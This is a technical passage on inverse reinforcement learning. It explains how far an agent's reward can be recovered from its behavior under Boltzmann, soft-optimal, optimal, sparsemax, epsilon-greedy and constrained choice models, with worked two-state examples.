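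A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda)$. Subtracting $V^*(s)$ from every action value in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the optimal advantages $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ produce the same policy. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\log\pi(a|s) = A^*(s,a)-c(s), \qquad c(s)=\lambda\log\sum_b\exp(A^*(s,b)/\lambda).$$

The unknown $c(s)$ is the same for every action in the state. The observer can find it because $V^*(s)$ is the largest action value in $s$, which means that the best action has an advantage of exactly zero. The best action is also the most probable one, so $\lambda\max_b\log\pi(b|s)=-c(s)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

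$$A^*(s,a) = \lambda\big(\log\pi(a|s)-\max_b\log\pi(b|s)\big).$$

The observer now knows every advantage. Since $Q^*=A^*+V^*$, the Bellman equation gives the reward as

$$r(s,a) = A^*(s,a)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $V$ can be any function, as it could for the soft-optimal demonstrator. Adding $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$ to both sides turns the right side into $A^*(s,a)+V(s)$, whose maximum over actions is $V(s)$. So $V$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the reward's optimal value function, $A^*$ is its advantage function, and the observed policy is its Boltzmann-rational policy.

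Consider the first two-state example again, in which the agent earns 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$. The Boltzmann-rational agent switches out of state 1 with probability 0.622 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.818. The inversion formula gives an advantage of $\log(0.378/0.622)\approx-0.5$ for staying in state 1 and $\log(0.182/0.818)\approx-1.5$ for leaving state 2. The other two advantages are zero, so

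$$\begin{aligned}
r(1,\text{stay}) &= -0.5+0.5\,V(1), & r(1,\text{switch}) &= V(1)-0.5\,V(2),\\
r(2,\text{stay}) &= 0.5\,V(2), & r(2,\text{switch}) &= -1.5+V(2)-0.5\,V(1).
\end{aligned}$$

Setting $V=(1,2)$ gives back the true reward. Setting $V=(1,0)$ gives the shaped reward from the first section, under which the agent earns 1 for arriving in state 2 and loses 2 for leaving it. Setting $V=(0,0)$ gives the advantage function, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, setting $V=0$ gives the log-policy, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses to represent the whole class. This reward is negative even for the best action, because that action's probability is below one.

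A soft-optimal agent and a Boltzmann-rational agent with the same true reward have different action probabilities, but an observer who applies the matching formula to either agent's probabilities arrives at the same set of rewards. Using the other agent's formula would generally give a different set.

The inversion also works for agents who plan badly in a known way. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that scores actions by their advantages under some fixed base policy $\pi_0$, as if it expected to follow its usual habits from the next step on. The average advantage under $\pi_0$ is zero in every state, so

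$$A^{\pi_0}(s,a) = \lambda\Big(\log\pi(a|s)-\sum_b\pi_0(b|s)\log\pi(b|s)\Big).$$

If the observer knows $\pi_0$, the remaining ambiguity is again shaping and successor redistribution. The Boltzmann-rational agent is the case where $\pi_0$ is optimal. The average then becomes a maximum, and $\pi_0$ picks only the actions that are most probable under the observed policy, so the observer can recover a suitable $\pi_0$ from that policy.

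### What an optimal policy fixes

When an optimal demonstrator uses every optimal action, the observer learns which advantages are zero. All the others are negative, by unknown amounts.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. A reward $r'$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $r$ if there is a function $\psi$ of the state such that, for every state and action,

$$r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\psi(s') \le \psi(s),$$

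with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $r$.

The function $\psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward $r'$. At least one action in each state is optimal under $r$, so the maximum of the left side over actions is $\psi(s)$, which is the Bellman optimality equation for $r'$. The gap between the two sides is how much worse $a$ is than the best action under $r'$. It is zero exactly for the actions that are optimal under $r$, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal actions. Conversely, if $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of $r'$ satisfies the condition.

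Writing the gap as $d(s,a)$ makes the comparison with the random demonstrators easier:

$$r'(s,a) = -d(s,a)+\psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\psi(s').$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with $-d$ in place of $A^*$. An observer of a Boltzmann-rational agent knows every $d(s,a)$, whereas an observer of an optimal agent knows only which of them are zero, and the others could be any positive numbers.

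In the two-state example, eliminating $\psi$ leaves two inequalities:

$$r(1,\text{stay}) < \tfrac12 r(1,\text{switch})+\tfrac12 r(2,\text{stay}), \qquad r(2,\text{switch}) < \tfrac32 r(2,\text{stay})-\tfrac12 r(1,\text{switch}).$$

Any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities are a possible reward for the optimal agent. Because the inequalities are strict, these rewards form a four-dimensional region, in which the observer can change all four a little, in any direction, without contradicting the data. An observer of either random agent also learns that the right side exceeds the left by exactly 0.5 in the first inequality and 1.5 in the second. These two equations in four unknowns leave a two-dimensional plane of possible rewards.

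| Demonstrator | What the policy fixes | Free dimensions in general | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal | How much worse each action is than the best one | $\lvert S\rvert$ | 2 of 4 |
| Optimal, one best action per state | Which action is best | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert$ | 4 of 4 |

Ties make an optimal policy more informative. If two actions are both optimal in a state, their action values must be equal, and this equation removes one dimension from the set of compatible rewards. If all actions tie in every state, the reward must be a shaped version of zero, which leaves $|S|$ dimensions, as many as a random demonstrator leaves.

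The counts grow if the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate show that successor redistribution then adds $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ dimensions. These don't overlap with the shaping dimensions, because shaping with a nonzero potential changes the values and redistribution doesn't. In the example, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ has eight entries, four of them for transitions that never happen. The random demonstrators leave six dimensions free, and the optimal one leaves all eight free.

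### Order and size

The models differ in whether behavior reveals only ordinal information (the order of the options) or also cardinal information (how far apart they are). Suppose a single state has three actions that earn 10, 9 and 0. An optimal agent always takes the first, and would still do so if the second earned 1 instead of 9. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda=1$ takes the second action about a third as often as the first when it earns 9, and about one eight-thousandth as often when it earns 1.

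An observer who knows only how the actions rank cannot always tell which option is better when one involves risk. For example, a coin flip between the first and third actions is worth 5 on average, which is better than the second action if the second earns 1 and worse if it earns 9.

Skalse and colleagues find the same contrast when the data are a person's judgments about which of two short stretches of behavior earned more reward. Suppose the person makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes, choosing each stretch with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by $\lambda$. If the person prefers a single transition to an empty stretch, which earns nothing, with probability $p$, the transition's reward is $\lambda\log(p/(1-p))$. Knowing these probabilities exactly therefore determines the reward of every possible transition, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. A person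 who never made mistakes would reveal less, because error-free comparisons cannot determine the reward's scale and sometimes determine little beyond the order of the stretches.

Even error-free comparisons occasionally reveal the relative sizes of rewards. With $\gamma=1/2$, a single reward of 1.5 is worth exactly as much as two successive rewards of 1. A person who judges them equal reveals the ratio between the two rewards, just as a tie between optimal actions removes a dimension of ambiguity. But such ties occur only for particular reward values, while Boltzmann mistakes give information about size in every comparison. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

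### The jump at zero temperature

The set of possible rewards does not widen gradually as $\lambda$ falls, even though both random demonstrators behave more and more like an optimal one.

At $\lambda=0.1$, the Boltzmann-rational agent in the example leaves state 2 about once in 3.3 million visits. The log-odds of leaving are $-15$, and multiplying them by $\lambda$ gives an advantage of $-1.5$, the same as at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.01$ the log-odds are $-150$ and the advantage is still $-1.5$. For any $\lambda>0$, however small, an observer who knows the exact policy recovers the same two-dimensional plane. At $\lambda=0$ the probability of leaving is zero, so its logarithm is undefined and the observer recovers only the four-dimensional region.

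This jump depends on knowing the policy perfectly. An observer with a thousand visits to state 2 would almost certainly see no departures at $\lambda=0.1$ and could not distinguish this agent from an optimal one. The data needed to measure the gaps rises steeply as $\lambda$ falls.

### Recovering the ranking of policies

Recovered rewards are often used to compare policies by their expected discounted reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models leave only the first two undetermined, so an observer of either demonstrator recovers the full ranking of policies.

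The proof uses $\eta(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy's expected discounted reward is $\sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in $\eta$. The values of $\eta that policies can achieve form a region with $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. If two non-constant linear functions put all the points of such a region in the same order, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple is a change of scale, and the constant corresponds to shaping, which adds the same amount to every policy's total.

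The ranking contains slightly less information than a random demonstrator's policy, which also fixes the reward's scale when the temperature is known. In the two-state example, the rewards that give the true ranking form a three-dimensional set, which lies between the plane for the random demonstrators and the region for the optimal one.

An observer of an optimal agent generally can't recover the ranking. For example, a second reward could pay 1 for either action in state 2, $-1$ for staying in state 1 and 0 for leaving it. This reward also satisfies both inequalities, so the optimal policy is still to switch out of state 1 and then stay in state 2. The table gives the expected discounted reward of each deterministic policy when the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

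| Policy | True reward | Shaped reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in state 1, stay in state 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in state 1, switch in state 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Shaping lowers every total by 1, so the order stays the same. The second reward reverses the order of "always stay" and "always switch". An observer of the optimal agent could not tell which of these two policies was better, which would matter if the best policy were unavailable. An observer of the Boltzmann-rational agent could tell, because the agent's two probabilities would be swapped under the second reward, so that it would switch out of state 1 with probability 0.818 and stay in state 2 with probability 0.622.

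Skalse and Abate prove that the optimal model has this problem in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. An optimal demonstrator can only show which set of actions is optimal in each state, and there are $(2^{|A|}-1)^{|S|}$ ways to pick a nonempty set in each. The two-state example therefore has nine possible observations but infinitely many rankings, so some rankings must produce the same observation. With one state and two actions, knowing which action is better, or that they tie, determines the whole ranking. A few rewards in larger environments also avoid the problem. For instance, if every action is optimal in every state, the observer can infer that all policies are equally good.

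In the same paper, Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards by the regret that confusing them could cause. This is how much true reward someone could lose by moving to a policy that scores at least as well under the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. In the example, replacing "always stay" with "always switch" based on the second reward loses 1 out of 1.5. Under either random model the possible loss is zero, since all the rewards that fit the data rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate don't calculate the worst case for the optimal model, but they expect it to be large in most environments.

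### Finding the best policy in random behavior

The ranking includes the best policy, so an observer can learn to act optimally from a suboptimal demonstrator. This is easy with Boltzmann-rational data, because the most frequent action in each state is an optimal one. But Skalse and Abate note that a soft-optimal agent may take a suboptimal action more often than the best one.

Suppose an agent with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$ chooses between going left and going right, neither of which gives immediate reward. On the left, both next actions give a reward of 0. On the right, one gives 0.2 and the other $-10$. Both paths then lead to the same state. Going right is better by 0.1, because the agent can get the reward of 0.2 one step later. But the soft-optimal agent goes left 56 percent of the time, because there it can choose at random without losing reward.

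An observer can do better than copying the most frequent action, which is going left, by treating $\lambda\log\pi$ as the reward and solving the ordinary planning problem with no entropy term. Going left then scores $-0.58$ for the first step and half of $-0.69$ for the second, or $-0.92$ in total. Going right scores $-0.82$, because the good action on that side has a probability close to one. Going right is therefore better by 0.1, which is the true difference.

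### Comparisons the ranking does not include

The ranking compares policies for a given starting state or distribution over starting states, so it doesn't determine how much better it is to start in one state than in another. Under the true reward in the example, the best achievable total is 1 from state 1 and 2 from state 2. Under the shaped reward, it is 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. Both rewards produce the same behavior, so you can't tell from the agent's actions whether moving it from state 1 to state 2 would make it better off.

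If both states are possible starting points, asking a person to compare a complete trajectory that begins in state 1 with one that begins in state 2 could fill this gap. Skalse and colleagues show that if the person's answers are Boltzmann-rational, such comparisons rule out every potential that differs between starting states. In the example, only an added constant would then remain undetermined.

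None of these guarantees holds when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards that fit the same behavior under one set of transition probabilities can have different optimal policies under another.

### Optimal actions that the demonstrator leaves out

Recovering the set of optimal policies from an optimal demonstrator requires assuming that it uses all of its optimal actions. Suppose staying in state 1 earned 0.5 rather than 0. Staying would then be worth $0.5+0.5\cdot1=1$, the same as switching, so both actions would be optimal. A demonstrator that broke the tie by always switching would behave as it does under the original reward, where only switching is optimal. The observer could not tell the two rewards apart, even though they have different sets of optimal policies.

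Skalse and Abate prove that every rule for leaving out optimal actions makes some two rewards with different optimal actions look the same. Suppose the demonstrator omits an optimal action under one reward. Some second reward has exactly the actions it does show as its full optimal set. If the demonstrator shows all of them under the second reward, the two rewards look the same. If it omits some, the same argument applies to the smaller set. The sets are finite and can never be empty, so the process must end with two rewards that look the same.

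An observer who wrongly believes that the demonstrator shows every optimal action will conclude that staying in state 1 is a mistake. Skalse and colleagues point out that any policy the observer computes from the resulting reward will still be optimal, because the error doesn't make any suboptimal action look optimal, so the observer only misses some good alternatives.

More ambiguity remains if the observer allows that the demonstrator may have omitted some optimal actions. The unused actions might then be just as good as the used ones, so the strict inequalities become weak and the zero reward fits the data again. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so optimizing it could produce any policy.

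The analysis also has to assume that how often an optimal demonstrator chooses each of several equally good actions reveals nothing about its reward function. Without this assumption, a demonstrator could in principle encode the entire function in the decimal digits of a single probability.

### Seeing trajectories instead of the policy

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's policy in every state, but trajectories reveal it only in the states that the demonstrator visits.

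For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this adds ambiguity only about the rewards in states it cannot reach. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, which also try every action.

An optimal demonstrator can leave reachable states unvisited. If the agent in the example starts in state 2, it stays there forever and the observer never sees it in state 1. The observer still learns something about state 1, because the agent could have gone there and didn't. Suppose the observer knew that staying in state 2 earns 1 and leaving it earns 0. Staying forever is worth 2, and leaving is worth half the value of state 1, so the value of state 1 must be less than 4. Staying in state 1 must therefore earn less than 2 and switching out of it less than 3, but there is no lower limit on either reward.

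These limits can change if the reward for leaving state 2 is also unknown. If that reward is −10, state 1 could be worth almost 24 and the agent would still not go there. Skalse and colleagues state the general rule using the inequality for optimality-preserving transformations. The observed actions must satisfy it with equality in visited states, and the observer may choose any nonempty set of optimal actions in unvisited states. Rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but if they give those states a high value, the reward for getting there must be low enough to offset it.

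This extra ambiguity does no harm if the agent starts in state 2, since every reward that fits the trajectories makes staying there optimal. It becomes harmful if the agent starts in state 1. A reward that gives 1.9 for staying in state 1, and otherwise agrees with the true one, also fits the trajectories. An agent that optimized it would stay in state 1 forever and get a true reward of 0, when it could have gotten 1 by switching.

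## Which kinds of randomness reveal the size of reward differences

To recover a reward, the observer uses the exponential choice formula only to compute the gaps between action values in each state from the action probabilities. Any other choice rule that lets the observer compute these gaps would work as well.

### Running a choice rule backward

Many choice rules come from replacing the entropy term in the soft-optimal agent's objective. At each step the agent collects $r(s,a)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s))$, where the regularizer $\Omega$ is a convex function that penalizes lopsided choices. In a state with action values $Q(s,a)$, it picks the probabilities $p$ that attain

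$$\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot)) = \max_p\Big\{\sum_a p_a\,Q(s,a)-\Omega(p)\Big\}.$$

$\Omega^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\Omega$, and $\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))$ equals the agent's value in $s$. If $Q(s,a)$ rises slightly, this value rises by that amount times the probability of $a$. The policy is therefore the gradient of the conjugate, $\pi(\cdot|s)=\nabla\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))$. Setting $\Omega=-\lambda H$ gives the log-sum-exp value and the exponential policy again.

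Adding a constant to every action value in a state raises $\Omega^*$ by the same constant, a standard property that *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) lists. The policy doesn't change, so no rule in this family can reveal more than the differences between action values in a state.

Suppose that $\Omega$ is differentiable and the agent gives every action positive probability. It could move a little probability from $b$ to $a$ or back again, and at the optimum neither move helps. So

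$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b) = \frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial p_a}-\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial p_b},$$

with the derivatives taken at the observed policy. For Shannon entropy, the kind used so far, the right side is $\lambda\log(\pi(a|s)/\pi(b|s))$. If the agent never takes $b$, it can only move probability toward $b$, and the equation weakens to "at least".

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit reward that fits the policy:

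$$t(s,a) = \frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial p_a}-\sum_b\pi(b|s)\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial p_b}+\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s)).$$

For Shannon entropy, $t$ is $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. Every shaped version of $t$ has been proved to fit as well, but that proof leaves open whether other rewards fit. For some regularizers, other rewards also fit.

### Agents that rule actions out

A soft-optimal agent gives every action positive probability. To let an imitator exclude unnecessary actions, Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) used a regularizer in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* that amounts to $\Omega(p)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\sum_a p_a^2-1\big)$. This is the negative of a Tsallis entropy, as *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) points out. Tsallis entropies have an adjustable index, which is 2 here and 1 for Shannon entropy. With $\lambda=1$,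 the policy is the sparsemax function, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed for neural networks in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Sparsemax returns the probability distribution closest to the vector of action values in Euclidean distance.

With two actions whose values differ by $d$, the agent takes the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1+d}{2} \qquad \text{for } -1\le d\le 1.$$

A reward gap of 0.6 makes the agent choose the better option with probability 0.8, so an observer who sees that probability can work out the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the agent always chooses the better option. Gaps of 1.01 and 1,000 therefore produce the same behavior, and the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1.

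With more actions, the observer can learn some gaps exactly but only bounds on others. For example, action values of 1, 0.7 and 0 give probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The first two probabilities differ by 0.3, which is also the gap between those actions' values. The observer learns only that the third action is at least 0.65 worse than the best.

In the two-state environment, the agent earns 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=1/2$. Under the quadratic regularizer with $\lambda=1$, it switches out of state 1 with probability 0.732 and never leaves state 2. The observer can infer that the gap in state 1 is 0.464, but only that the gap in state 2 is at least 1. The true gap in state 2 is 1.464. Even if the observer knew the other three rewards, the reward for leaving state 2 could therefore be anything up to 0.464.

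The rewards that fit this agent fill half of a three-dimensional space, compared with a plane for the soft-optimal agent and a four-dimensional region for the optimal agent. The observer also cannot fully recover the ranking of policies. Under the true reward, "always switch" and "stay in state 1, switch in state 2" are equally good. But the data also fit a reward of 0.4 for leaving state 2, which would make "always switch" better, and a reward of $-1$, which would make the other policy better.

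At other temperatures $\lambda$, the cutoff is a gap of $\lambda$. Martins and Astudillo note that sparsemax reaches its zero-temperature behavior before the temperature gets to zero. In the example, the agent is indistinguishable from an optimal one when $\lambda$ is 0.5 or less.

### The slope at zero probability

Whether a rule has a cutoff depends on the regularizer's slope at zero probability. Shannon entropy has an infinite slope there, so the agent always gains by giving an unused action some small enough probability, however bad the action is. The quadratic regularizer has a finite slope there, so the agent gives a bad enough action zero probability.

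*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) studies entropies of the form $\sum_a h(p_a)$, where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. It links zero probabilities to a finite reward gap at which the best action becomes certain, and gives that gap as $h'(0)-h'(1)$. For two options, *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) states that such a gap exists exactly when the regularizer's slope stays finite as the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

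For a Tsallis entropy with index $\alpha>1$, in the normalization of the 2019 paper, the formula gives a cutoff of $1/(\alpha-1)$. The cutoff is 1 for the quadratic regularizer and 2 for $\alpha=1.5$, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. As $\alpha$ becomes large, the cutoff shrinks toward zero and the agent becomes greedy. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the index as adjusting policies from dense to sparse.

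Not every Tsallis entropy produces sparse policies, however. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an index of 1/2, for which

$$\pi(a|s) = \Big(\frac{\lambda}{x(s)-Q(s,a)}\Big)^2,$$

where $x(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. These probabilities are always positive, and the gap between $a$ and $b$ is $\lambda\big(1/\sqrt{\pi(b|s)}-1/\sqrt{\pi(a|s)}\big)$. Bad actions even show up more often than under Shannon entropy. With two actions, $\lambda=1$ and a gap of 10, the agent takes the worse one about once in 120 choices, compared with once in 22,000 for a soft-optimal agent.

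### Noise that ignores the size of the gap

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks uniformly among all actions. Every action has positive probability, but these probabilities do not depend on how much better the best action is. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the policy identifies the best action but not its advantage over the others. However, the random actions can take the agent into states that an optimal agent would avoid, so the observer sees which action is best there too.

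The table shows what an observer could infer about the gap between two actions under each rule, with $\lambda=1$ for the regularized agents and $\varepsilon=0.4$ for the epsilon-greedy agent.

| Choice rule | Takes one action 80% of the time | Always takes the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Gap is 1.39 | Cannot happen |
| Tsallis entropy, index 1/2 | Gap is 1.12 | Cannot happen |
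| Quadratic (sparsemax) | Gap is 0.6 | Gap is at least 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Gap is positive | Cannot happen |

The same 80 percent choice probability corresponds to three different reward gaps under three of the choice rules. Under the fourth, the observer can tell only which reward is larger. To find the size of the gap, the observer therefore has to know the choice rule as well as the probabilities.

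Recent work on identifiability has mostly used Shannon entropy, which Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) call the standard setting in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure how much an environment reveals by the curvature of the agent's optimal value as a function of the reward. For a single choice between two actions, this reduces to how much the probability $p$ responds to a small change in the gap. Where the response is zero, more demonstrations don't help determine the gap's size. Under Shannon entropy, the response is $p(1-p)/\lambda$, which is never zero. Under the quadratic regularizer, it is $1/(2\lambda)$ below the cutoff and zero above it. For an epsilon-greedy agent, it is zero everywhere except at a tie, where the probability jumps.

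The reward changes that behavior cannot reveal depend on the true reward for a sparse agent, but not for the soft-optimal agents that Villin and colleagues study. In the example, if staying in state 2 earned 0.3 instead of 1, the gap there would be 0.39, and the observer could recover the whole reward up to shaping.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Rolland and colleagues extend their identifiability results from soft-optimal agents to agents with any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that identifiability up to shaping can fail when the regularizer is not an entropy like Shannon's. The two results can't both hold for the quadratic regularizer, which is strongly convex and differentiable but is not an entropy like Shannon's.

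The problem arises because Rolland and colleagues treat $\nabla\Omega$ as the inverse of $\nabla\Omega^*$. This works, up to a constant in each state, when every action has positive probability. If some action has zero probability, many sets of action values lead to the same policy, and $\nabla\Omega$ returns only one of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With Shannon entropy, the agent takes the better action 88 percent of the time, and the inversion correctly returns a difference of 2. With the quadratic regularizer, the agent always takes the better action, and the inversion returns 1, the smallest difference that produces this behavior.

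The extension is therefore right for policies that use every action, including those of a quadratic agent whose gaps are small enough, but it fails for policies that give some actions zero probability. Even for policies that use every action, its formula needs a correction because it includes only the first of the three terms in $t$. The other two add up to a constant for Shannon entropy, but they can vary by state for other regularizers, and leaving them out can give a reward that doesn't fit the policy. The correction changes the computed reward but not the conclusion about identifiability, because the observer can calculate the missing terms from the policy.

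Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterize the full set of rewards. If the regularizer is differentiable and the agent reaches every state, the rewards that fit are

$$r(s,a) = t(s,a)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-c(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is zero for actions the agent takes and any nonnegative number for actions it never takes. The observer can always make an unused action worse. The extra term disappears if the gradient of the regularizer grows without bound as any probability approaches zero, a condition that their 2024 paper calls steepness. Shannon entropy meets it, as does the Tsallis entropy with index 1/2.

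Differentiability also matters, because a penalty with a kink can hide the size of the reward gap even when the agent uses both actions. Suppose an agent takes the first of two actions with probability $p$ and incurs an extra penalty of $\kappa|p-\tfrac12|$ for departing from an even split. It will split its choices evenly whenever the gap lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so an observer who sees an even split learns only that the gap is in that range.

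Zero probabilities thus explain the disagreement about regularizers, but not the other failure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found, which involves safety constraints and can occur even when the agent uses every action.

### Binding safety constraints

In a constrained decision process, each action also has a cost $\Psi(s,a)$, and the agent must keep its expected discounted cost within a limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to limit the time it spends on a busy street. A constraint binds when the agent's expected discounted cost equals the limit.

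The earlier one-state agent, with Shannon entropy and rewards of 0 and 2, would normally take the better action 88 percent of the time. If a rule caps that at 75 percent, the agent will take it exactly 75 percent of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the cap will compute a reward gap of $\log 3\approx1.10$, while one who does will conclude that the gap is at least 1.10, since any larger gap would produce the same behavior.

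Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a strictly convex regularizer, the constrained agent behaves like an unconstrained one with reward $r-\xi\Psi$. The weight $\xi\ge0$ on the cost $\Psi$ is 0.90 in this example. Behavior reveals $r-\xi\Psi$ but not how much of it comes from the reward and how much from the weighted cost. For each binding constraint, the observer can therefore add any nonnegative multiple of its cost function to a reward that fits, and the result will also fit. Constraints that don't bind add no such ambiguity.

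In the two-state example, the soft-optimal agent with $\lambda=1$ spends about 61 percent of its discounted time in state 2 if it is equally likely to start in either state. If a rule limits that share to half, the observer can raise both rewards in state 2 by the same amount without changing the predicted behavior. The set of rewards that fit the behavior grows from two dimensions to three, and the observer can't tell whether the agent finds state 2 somewhat attractive or would stay there forever if it could.

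A constraint can be the only reason an agent randomizes. Suppose an agent with no regularizer chooses between rewards of 0 and 1, again with a limit of 75 percent on the probability of the better action. It will take that action 75 percent of the time, and would do the same for any positive reward difference. An observer who mistook it for a soft-optimal agent would infer a precise reward difference from odds that reflect only the limit. Epsilon-greedy choices likewise maximize expected value subject to each of the $|A|$ actions having a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$.

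Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 36-cell grid to test how much ignoring constraints harms reward recovery. The demonstrator received a reward of 0.5 in two of the cells and nothing elsewhere, and could spend at most 2 percent of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. They recovered rewards from the demonstrator's exact behavior, then lifted the limits and computed the best policy for each recovered reward. When the recovery method accounted for the limits, these policies came within 0.002 of the best achievable objective.

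When the method had ignored the limits, the shortfall after they were removed was 0.29 for rewards with 20 parameters and 0.59 for rewards with 36. The more flexible rewards had done better while the limits were in force, with a shortfall of 0.01 against 0.10. With more parameters, the method could imitate the limits more closely by penalizing the restricted areas, but those penalties stayed in the reward after the limits were gone.

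## When the dynamics determine a reward that depends only on the state

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by considering fewer rewards. The most common restriction is to state-only rewards, which depend on the agent's state but not its action. They suit a robot whose only goal is to reach a certain place, or an investor who cares about wealth but not individual trades.

Knowing that the reward depends only on the state helps identify it, because shaping usually makes such a reward depend on the action. Shaping adds $w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)w(s')$, and the sum varies with the action wherever the agent can influence the expected $w$ of the next state. An observer can therefore rule out every potential $w$ for which this happens. The remaining ambiguity depends on the transition probabilities, which determine what the agent can influence.

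### A test that a policy can fail

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, every reward that fits the policy has the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

If the reward is state-only, the right side must be the same for every action. Subtracting the formula for a reference action $a_0$ from the formula for $a$ gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a_0)\big)\,v(s').$$

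In matrix form this is $\lambda(\log\pi_a-\log\pi_{a_0})=\gamma(P_a-P_{a_0})v$, where $\pi_a$ lists the probability of action $a$ in each state and $P_a$ is the matrix of next-state probabilities under $a$. An agent with a state-only reward prefers one action to another only because of where the actions lead, so differences in expected future value determine its log-odds.

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some $v$ solves these equations for all actions. The derivation above proves the "only if" direction. Conversely, if $v$ solves the equations, the formula for $r(s,a)$ gives the same number for every action in a state, and by the shaping theorem this reward produces the policy.

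In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the agent stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Its log-odds of staying are $\log 4$ in A and $-\log 4$ in B. Staying in A leads to A and switching leads to B, while in B it is the other way round, so the equations are

$$\log 4 = 0.5\,(v(A)-v(B)), \qquad -\log 4 = 0.5\,(v(B)-v(A)).$$

Both give $v(A)-v(B)=2\log 4\approx2.77$. The agent can move to either state from both A and B, so the value it can obtain after the current step is the same in each. The difference in value therefore comes entirely from the current reward, which is also 2.77 higher in A than in B.

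The equations agree only because the two log-odds are negatives of each other. If the agent stayed in B 30 percent of the time instead of 20, the equation for B would give $v(A)-v(B)\approx1.69$, contradicting the 2.77 from A, and no state-only reward would fit. The soft-optimal agent from the first section also fails this test, as it should, because its reward depends on its action. It earns 1 for staying in state 2 and nothing otherwise. Its log-odds of choosing state 2 as its next state are 0.35 in state 1 and 1.35 in state 2, whereas a state-only reward would make them equal.

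The test always rules out some policies. It has $|S|(|A|-1)$ equations but only $|S|-1$ effective unknowns, because adding a constant to $v$ doesn't affect the equations. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 40 equations and 9 effective unknowns, so an arbitrary policy would almost never pass.

Passing the test shows that a state-only reward could explain the policy, but not that the true reward is state-only. The policy in the example also fits a reward of −2.77 for leaving A, 2.77 for leaving B and 0 for staying. Passing is stronger evidence of a state-only reward in a large environment, where a policy that came from an action-dependent reward would have to satisfy many equations by coincidence.

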